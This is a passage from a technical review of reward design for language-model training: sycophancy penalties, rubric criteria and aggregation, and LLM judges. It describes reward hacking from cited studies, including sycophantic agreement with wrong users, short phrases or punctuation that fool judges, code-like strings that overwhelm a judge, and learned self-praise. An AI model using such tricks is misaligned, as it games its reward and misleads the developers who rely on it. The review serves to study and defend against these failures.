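They did not train an assistant with either version. As evidence that penalties work, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which used a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity. Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 examples to tell sycophantic answers from others. When they trained it only on matters of opinion, it flagged any agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added factual examples in which an answer counted as sycophantic only if the user and the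 assistant were both wrong. The finished probe was 94% accurate on held-out examples.

They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-n, with n up to 32, to choose feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. With the original reward from UltraRM, an open reward model, larger n made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while with the penalty it made the feedback depend less on it. However, the probe's training examples included feedback on other poems, so the experiment didn't test the penalty on an unfamiliar task. It also didn't measure the quality of the chosen feedback, or whether the assistant still agreed with users who were right. When Fein and colleagues removed an agreement direction from reward models, the models became worse at favouring agreement with users who were right.

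Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, came closer to a full test. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria, including sycophancy. They raised the penalty for sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set for each prompt, and fine-tuned three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters on those answers. The models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The effect carried over to arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. The penalty remains untested in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new answers and has many more chances to produce a sycophantic one that the penalty misses.

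### Why the detector matters most

Every version of the penalty needs a detector for sycophantic agreement, and strong optimisation will exploit whatever the detector misses. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses one agreeing answer in five, perhaps because those answers don't say "yes" and only wish the customer luck with the return next month. At an optimisation strength of 2, agreement rises to 37% instead of staying at 30%. At a strength of 10, it reaches 93%, and nearly all of it is the kind the detector misses. Agreement would have reached 98% without any penalty, so at this strength the penalty does little except change how the assistant agrees.

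Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Implied agreement is hard to tell from neutrality, and the detector, like a reward model, may become less accurate as training changes the answers. An agreement penalty, like any other repair, also needs to be checked for side effects, since Lamparth and colleagues found that reducing one bias can strengthen another. An assistant penalised for agreeing could learn to contradict customers needlessly or to avoid saying anything definite.

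The detector also needs a way to check whether the user's claim is false. For the returns deadline, it can compare the claim with the rule. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) similarly uses a GRPO reward that combines an agreement penalty with a score for following the evidence supplied in the prompt. But where no such evidence exists, as in a quarrel between friends, a penalty on all agreement would also penalise the assistant for supporting people who are right.

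Gaebler and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the assistant's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the assistant praises a poem only when the user likes it, the opinion changed the verdict, and nobody has to decide how good the poem is. This works well when the user's opinion carries no information about the right answer, but less well when, for example, a customer says that a colleague promised 90 days, because that may be true and should change the reply. Random scoring errors also left some sycophancy in place, because when the grader misjudges which of two answers is more sycophantic, even a large penalty can favour the wrong one.

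### Whether AI feedback avoids the problem

Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results support replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI feedback. Papadatos and Freedman provide some evidence for using AI feedback. When they used Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI preferences, best-of-n made feedback on poems less sycophantic even without a penalty. They caution that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn the bias, and that the language model that supplied its preferences was itself sycophantic.

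AI feedback can also favour agreement, even when the model is instructed to avoid it. Gaebler and colleagues had each of their three models rank answers according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They then estimated how much weight each criterion carried in the rankings. Sycophancy had a positive weight for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a weight near zero for Qwen3 14B, and a negative weight for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

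The criteria in a rubric can also reward agreement over correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers used GRPO to train one copy of a small Llama model on that rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. They agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the average difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and nearly 3 at the end, as the theory would predict. However, the researchers had searched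 for values likely to have this effect, and for 20 values chosen at random the differences went in both directions.

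## Writing a rubric and combining its criteria

A single badly chosen criterion, like the one that favoured avoiding corrections, can make a rubric reward the wrong behaviour. A rubric used for training also needs an aggregation rule, which combines the verdicts on its criteria into one reward. This rule can ruin a rubric even when all the criteria are sensible.

### Who writes the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. The models worked from a reference answer to each question and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The average rubric had 7.5 criteria.

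One question describes a man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. Here is a shortened version of its rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave each label.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | Essential | 1.0 |
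| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Says what the blood values indicate | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Rubrics were more useful when the model writing them had reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, an assistant trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% when o3-mini was given reference answers and 32.0% when it wasn't. Training on the doctors' own rubrics gave 34.8%, so o3-mini's rubrics were about as useful as the doctors' when it had reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than rubrics written for each one. A shop could use past replies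 as references, but it would have to check them first, because T-Tech found that many of its operators' claims had no support in the documents.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, based their checklists on failures instead of reference answers. Four models of different sizes answered each request. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. An assistant trained on these checklists met every constraint in 75.3% of the tasks in FollowBench, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 72.8% for one trained on checklists written from the request alone.

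They also had to add one criterion to every checklist by hand, because in early experiments the assistant sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. This criterion had the maximum weight and required a direct reply in a suitable tone, without excessive or off-topic material. A list of what makes one particular answer good can easily omit requirements that seem too obvious to write down.

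### Turning verdicts into a reward

The usual rule is a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues call it explicit aggregation, and they calculate

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The question was what dose to give, but the acidosis rubric can score an answer that omits the dose well above one that gives it. The rubric's weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose, explains why it is only a partial correction and warns about going too fast, but meets no other criterion, scores 2.6 ÷ 5.3, or 0.49.

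In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. With this method, researchers don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see exactly how the judge combined the criteria. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

The importance labels did not improve the HealthBench score, which was 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% with the same rubrics without labels. Rubrics with only the essential criteria led to a score of 34.9%, so including the less important criteria seems to have helped more than labeling them.

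Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence if the judge gives graded scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. With equal weights, if quoting the order number raises the judge's score by 8 on average and a sincere apology raises it by 2, the order number counts four times as much in the sum.

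Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even with true labels for every criterion, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With one small judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors, so the apology's score would become four times as noisy relative to the order number's. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

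### What rubric rewards achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. Compared with a judge that scored answers out of ten without a rubric, the best rubric reward produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that test has an answer key.

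Much of the improvement also came from the reference answers. In the smaller HealthBench experiment, a model trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer scored 23.9%. Giving the judge the reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, nearly two-thirds of the way to the 35.9% reached with rubrics.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with other sources of feedback by using each to train an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better on every benchmark.

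| Feedback | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only feedback that improved results on all five benchmarks, including IFEval, which isn't in the table. The comparison with the same judge shows that the gain came from the checklist rather than from a larger judge model. But the reward model did better on Arena-Hard and, by a wide margin, on AlpacaEval, both of which use ordinary requests from users. The paper's title therefore seems too strong, since checklists were better for obeying explicit constraints but missed something about general conversation that the reward model captured.

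This experiment also gave the assistant little opportunity to exploit the checklist, because it used DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers instead of repeatedly sampling new ones. With GRPO, a model that finds a shortcut to meeting criteria can produce more answers that use it in the next round, and training reinforces those too.

### How a weighted sum gets exploited

A medical rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria. Six concern triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), including one for an emergency referral. The other four cover general advice, such as drinking enough fluids. Answer A meets only the six triage criteria, while Answer B meets every criterion except the referral.

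| Aggregation | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten separate criteria | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Six triage criteria count only together, and so do the other four | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When the criteria are summed, B loses only a tenth of the reward for leaving out the referral and gains more than that from its general advice. Grouping reverses the order because meeting only five of the six triage criteria now earns nothing.

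Grouping works here only because the triage group is larger. If triage had four of the ten criteria and the second group had the other six, B would win again, because it would score 0.6 for meeting all six in the second group and A would score 0.4 for meeting all four in triage.

A heavier weight on the referral could also fix the sum, but only if it exceeded the combined weight of the four advice criteria. Tripling the referral's weight isn't enough, because B would still lead 9 to 8. The same condition determined which rooms the cleaning robot's reward could safely omit.

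Reinforcement learning is likely to exploit this weakness because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Including a reminder about fluids and recognising an emergency each add 0.1 to the reward. A small model can add the reminder to nearly any answer, but it may not have the clinical reasoning to recognise an emergency.

Adding criteria separately also ignores how they depend on each other. For example, a shop's assistant could earn credit for clearly explaining how to claim a refund that the customer isn't entitled to. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records which criteria are prerequisites for others and reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites have probably failed. This worked better than either a plain sum or removing the credit entirely.

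### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how training on a weighted sum of criteria affected medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

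| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

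With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by more than half, and most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the sum was working. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that conversation. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

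The reward showed signs of this problem before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it (1.1). Adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference. An answer could therefore gain reward by dropping its main advice and mentioning one more medical term. Any developer can run this check on a rubric with a few thousand judgments.

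### Length, judges and the KL penalty

Answer length doesn't seem to explain the low appropriateness scores, although the trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. This test alone doesn't rule out length, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Stronger evidence comes from the model trained with ProRubric, which wrote longer answers than the length-limited model (9,800 characters against 6,800) but scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness.

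A quirk of one judge doesn't explain the fall either. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.84. Both judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

A KL penalty strong enough to restore most of the lost appropriateness also prevented most of the learning, leaving coverage at 28.4. Weaker penalties reduced coverage and restored little of the lost appropriateness.

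Reweighting the criteria didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting or duplicates, and penalised needless tests. But the worked example shows that a threefold weight can be too small when there are many easy criteria, so the result doesn't rule out that larger weights would help.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on good answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. This suggests that the problem was using the rubrics as an additive reward, not the medical data. The fine-tuned model scored higher on appropriateness than any model trained with rubric rewards, and about as well as the best of them on the main HealthBench score. It did worse elsewhere, including on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where it lost 5.7 points and the ProRubric model lost only 0.1.

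### How much grouping recovered

ProRubric changes the aggregation by scoring criteria in groups. Before training, a language model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives each group one yes-or-no verdict, and a response that passes earns the combined weight of the group's criteria.

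This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. But the untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness, so training with the repaired reward still made the answers considerably less appropriate. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the detailed criteria. That may be true, but a clinic would probably not accept that loss of appropriateness in exchange for more detail.

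In medicine, rewriting the criteria contributed little to the improvement. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave an appropriateness score of 34.9, and having the judge read the whole list and give one overall mark gave 36.7. Allowing partial credit within ProRubric's groups gave 36.3. The benefit seems to come from not rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from the all-or-nothing rule. This would also help explain why a single overall mark did best for Gunjal and colleagues.

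All-or-nothing groups can even make learning harder. If a model meets each criterion independently, then

value of improving one criterion = group's share of the weight × probability of meeting all the others in the group

The six triage criteria carry 0.6 of the weight. If the model meets each of the other five half the time, raising the sixth by ten percentage points adds about 0.002 to the average reward, compared with 0.01 under the sum. If it meets each of the others 95% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.046. Grouping therefore rewards finishing a nearly complete group but gives little guidance to a model that still fails most of it. With all the criteria in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers, which gives GRPO no training signal.

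Part of the remaining loss comes from adding the groups together. One training rubric, for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria. ProRubric turned them into four groups.

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Tests to expect | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that fails to treat the case as an emergency but passes the other three groups scores 174 ÷ 233, or 0.75. One that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25. The group on possible causes has more weight because the original rubric covered them in more detail. A developer could instead multiply the whole reward by the emergency verdict, as T-Tech did with factual precision, but none of the variants in the study did this.

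The researchers also tested adding a fixed criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It resembles the criterion that Viswanathan and colleagues added by hand. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the weighted sum, 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with a single overall mark. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria. Even so, it appears that the reward must explicitly include staying in scope if the assistant is meant to do so.

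### Where the damage was smaller

The collapse seen in medicine did not occur in every field. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and creative or practical writing, and scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria, such as putting the main request first and avoiding repetition. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the weighted-sum model's answers to the untrained model's, again excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

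| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred training | GPT-5.6-luna preferred training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 34% | 6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 100% | 99% |

Writing improved on every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, although its answers had become more repetitive and scored somewhat lower on the general criteria. The judges disagreed entirely about the science answers, which training had made more complete but less focused.

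The type of criteria explains some of this. Just naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, with no clear gain in writing or science. A scientific criterion may require the model to derive a formula, and mentioning the formula isn't enough. But adding correct material that no criterion required raised the reward in all four fields, by 10.8 to 22.7 points, so the summed reward encouraged longer answers even where empty mentions brought no clear gain. The researchers don't know why writing improved anyway.

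Customer service probably falls between dialogue and medicine. Much of it is ordinary conversation, but a reply about a refund also contains one decision that extra advice cannot replace.

### Making answers compete on each quality

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a chat assistant and tracked its scores on five groups of rubric criteria: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising, but communication style stopped improving and conciseness scores fell steadily. The model was meeting more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material. The lower conciseness scores had little effect on the total because style had few criteria and a small share of the weight.

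The proposed remedy applies GRPO's advantage formula to each quality separately. For style, for example, it takes an answer's style score, subtracts the mean style score of all the sampled answers to the same prompt, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those scores. It then averages the results across qualities, so a quality with two criteria counts as much as one with twelve.

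If the two qualities are triage and general advice, and the group contains only answers A and B, A gets +1 for triage and −1 for advice. B gets the reverse, so both average zero. B no longer wins by 0.9 to 0.6, but A doesn't win either, because the method treats triage and general advice as equally important. The method also gives the one criterion B misses as much effect as the four A misses. That helps when the missed criterion is a referral, but a single mistake by the judge could have just as much effect.

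Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps and averaged its Arena-Hard scores over the last third of training, when they expected reward hacking to appear.

| Reward | Average late score |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 |
| Plain average of the five qualities | 64.8 |
| Competition within each quality | 72.5 |

The plain average did worse than the original sum. The qualities whose scores varied most between answers dominated the average, much as the criteria with the largest gains dominate a sum of graded scores. Having answers compete within each quality corrected for this difference in spread. Answers still grew longer late in training, but at the end they averaged 4,496 instead of 5,180 by the researchers' measure of length.

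On medical questions, where the training rubrics were more evenly balanced, the method improved the HealthBench score late in training by only 1.9 points over the weighted sum. Rubric Dropout, which leaves out random criteria during training, did about as well. Balancing qualities seems most useful when a rubric is lopsided.

Balancing criteria can't make up for a quality that the rubric omits, and most rubrics in these experiments covered only two to five qualities per prompt. When Xia and colleagues trained on a Skywork reward model instead of the rubrics, the Arena-Hard score late in training was 77.1, well above the score from any rubric-only reward. Their best result, 79.6, came from combining the rubrics with the part of the reward model's score that the rubrics couldn't predict. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, and its preferences may resemble the reward model's.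 But a reward model also beat rubrics on ordinary conversation in the AlpacaEval experiment, so developers of general assistants have some reason to use both.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also search for missing criteria before the model exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" If the rubric checks only the city's name, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

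RubricArmor runs up to seven rounds of attack and repair. In each round, an attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and matters. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.

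On nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came mostly from better wording and choice of criteria. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out the bad answers. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets the revised rubrics did worse than rubrics written in one attempt.

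Yang and colleagues then used GRPO to train three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the weakest model, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing rubrics reached 22.8%. For the strongest, Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, barely more than the 42.2% from a simpler checklist. RubricArmor kept its advantage after adjustments for length and formatting, and the researchers count this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They didn't track whether true quality fell as the rubric reward rose.

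The attacker, the quality judge and the repairer all ran on the same language model, so a defect the model can't detect may survive every round. All three would also need the shop's refund rules, as human annotators would.

RubricArmor also doesn't change how the criteria are combined. An attack succeeds only if the bad answer meets every criterion, so answer B, which lacks the referral but scores 0.9, wouldn't count as a successful attack. A developer who plans to use a weighted sum could add another kind of attack, in which the attacker leaves out the most important item and tries to outscore a good answer on the remaining criteria.

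## Choosing a judge and separating its errors from the rubric's

Attacking a rubric before training can expose missing criteria, but the reward also depends on the judge that applies the rubric. When a bad answer gets a high score, the judge may have wrongly marked some criteria as met, which a better judge would fix. But the answer may also meet every criterion because the rubric leaves out what is wrong with it, and in that case a better judge won't help.

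*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) describes a way to separate a judge's errors from the rubric's. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the reward. A reference panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the two scores therefore came from the judges.

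### Measuring candidate judges

Before training, the model answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific questions. The researchers compared each candidate judge's verdict on every criterion with the panel's majority verdict.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly passed | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
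| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The "wrongly passed" figures, which the paper calls false-positive rates, are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the problem. Training reinforces whatever the judge passes, so the share of passes that are wrong matters more. Suppose an answer meets 30 of 100 medical criteria, close to the untrained model's level. GPT-4o-mini would miss about 7 of the 30 and wrongly pass about 10 of the other 70, so 31% of its passes would be wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure would be 15%.

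GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones. GPT-OSS-20B's agreement was within two points of GPT-OSS-120B's, so a developer may not need the largest judge.

### Tracking undeserved credit during training

To separate real improvement from answers that merely fool the judge, the researchers used what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they looked at criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check, and calculated

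exploitation rate = weight of new passes that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new passes

Suppose all criteria have equal weight and the training judge newly passes 40 of them. If all three panel members reject 26 of the 40, the exploitation rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, so the rate probably understates the problem.

| Judge used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
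|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't fooling the judge more often, because the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new passes once the real improvements run out. Other measurements also show that training with the weak judge went on too long. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Training with the weak judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, but further training undid about a fifth of that gain, leaving the score at 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

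Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers under the weak judge, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The researchers trained each combination of model and judge only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar quantity, the share of criteria that the training judge passes but a stronger judge from another model family rejects.

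### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted these into three kinds of error, shown here with examples of how each might appear in the shop's replies.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The reply must give the returns deadline and say when it starts, but gives only the deadline |
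| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The reply must tell the customer to send the parcel back, but says only that a refund will follow |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The reply must give the returns deadline, but gives the delivery time |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The instructions already told every judge to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met all of it, so repeating that instruction probably won't help much. A developer could instead ask the judge about each part separately and have a program give credit only when every part passes. The categories are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.4 wrote the error descriptions and was also on the panel that identified the errors.

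### Which flaws training finds

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cruder judge error, discovered when a training run collapsed and the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write phrases that announce a solution and then stop. The judge passed these answers even though it had been given the correct one. In later tests, some large open models accepted one such phrase 60 to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. Larger judges were often easier to fool, and neither asking for reasoning first nor taking a majority vote reliably helped. Retraining a judge on 20,000 solution openings with no content, labelled as wrong, almost eliminated the problem, and the judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

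Similar failures can occur with agents that use tools. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) saw an agent learn to overwhelm its judge with code-like strings, until they added a check on the style of its messages.

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore multiplies how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time earns about one.

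They tested this on math problems with a small model, which they first fine-tuned to produce 14 such patterns because it almost never produced them on its own. Training exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of the 12. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. On hard problems, training exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted the patterns more often.

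Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO's advantage formula helps explain this, because it gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of eight, a trick has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only answer to pass and 0.58 if it is one of six. A developer can therefore sample the starting model on its hardest prompts and check which bad answers the judge accepts.

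### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each answer, so it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting one known bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, so the researchers can track the two parts separately.

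Qwen3-4B was trained with four planted biases on two kinds of task. The table gives the step at which hacking began, defined as the first step at which both the extra reward and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

| Planted preference | Instruction following | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 68 |
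| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | No hacking |

Hacking began sooner when the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so learning to do the task well initially worked against self-praise. The researchers suspect that the two runs without hacking needed more time because the features were rare in those tasks. These explanations are tentative because there were only six cases of hacking.

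Training with the planted self-praise bias made the model worse at following instructions. It scored 23.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 31.7% for the untrained model and 33.3% for the model trained without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5, so a developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have picked the wrong model.

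The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. By comparing early answers with late ones, it found the hacking in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Self-praise, for example, is easier to recognise as a learned habit when it becomes steadily more common than when it appears in a single answer, where it may look harmless.

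### When a good judge applies a bad rubric

Comparing the training judge with the panel can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because both use the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also asked the panel to compare the trained and original models' answers without the rubric. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

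| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three panel members rated overall quality lower after training. Using a stronger judge reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about 1 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

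The judges without the rubric weren't entirely neutral, though. They had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical answers, but they amount to a short general rubric aimed at the faults that training had produced. The result was much closer on HealthBench questions, where the answers had grown less. Among 718 questions with a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the judges without it preferred the original model's answer on 57%. No human experts compared the two models' answers.

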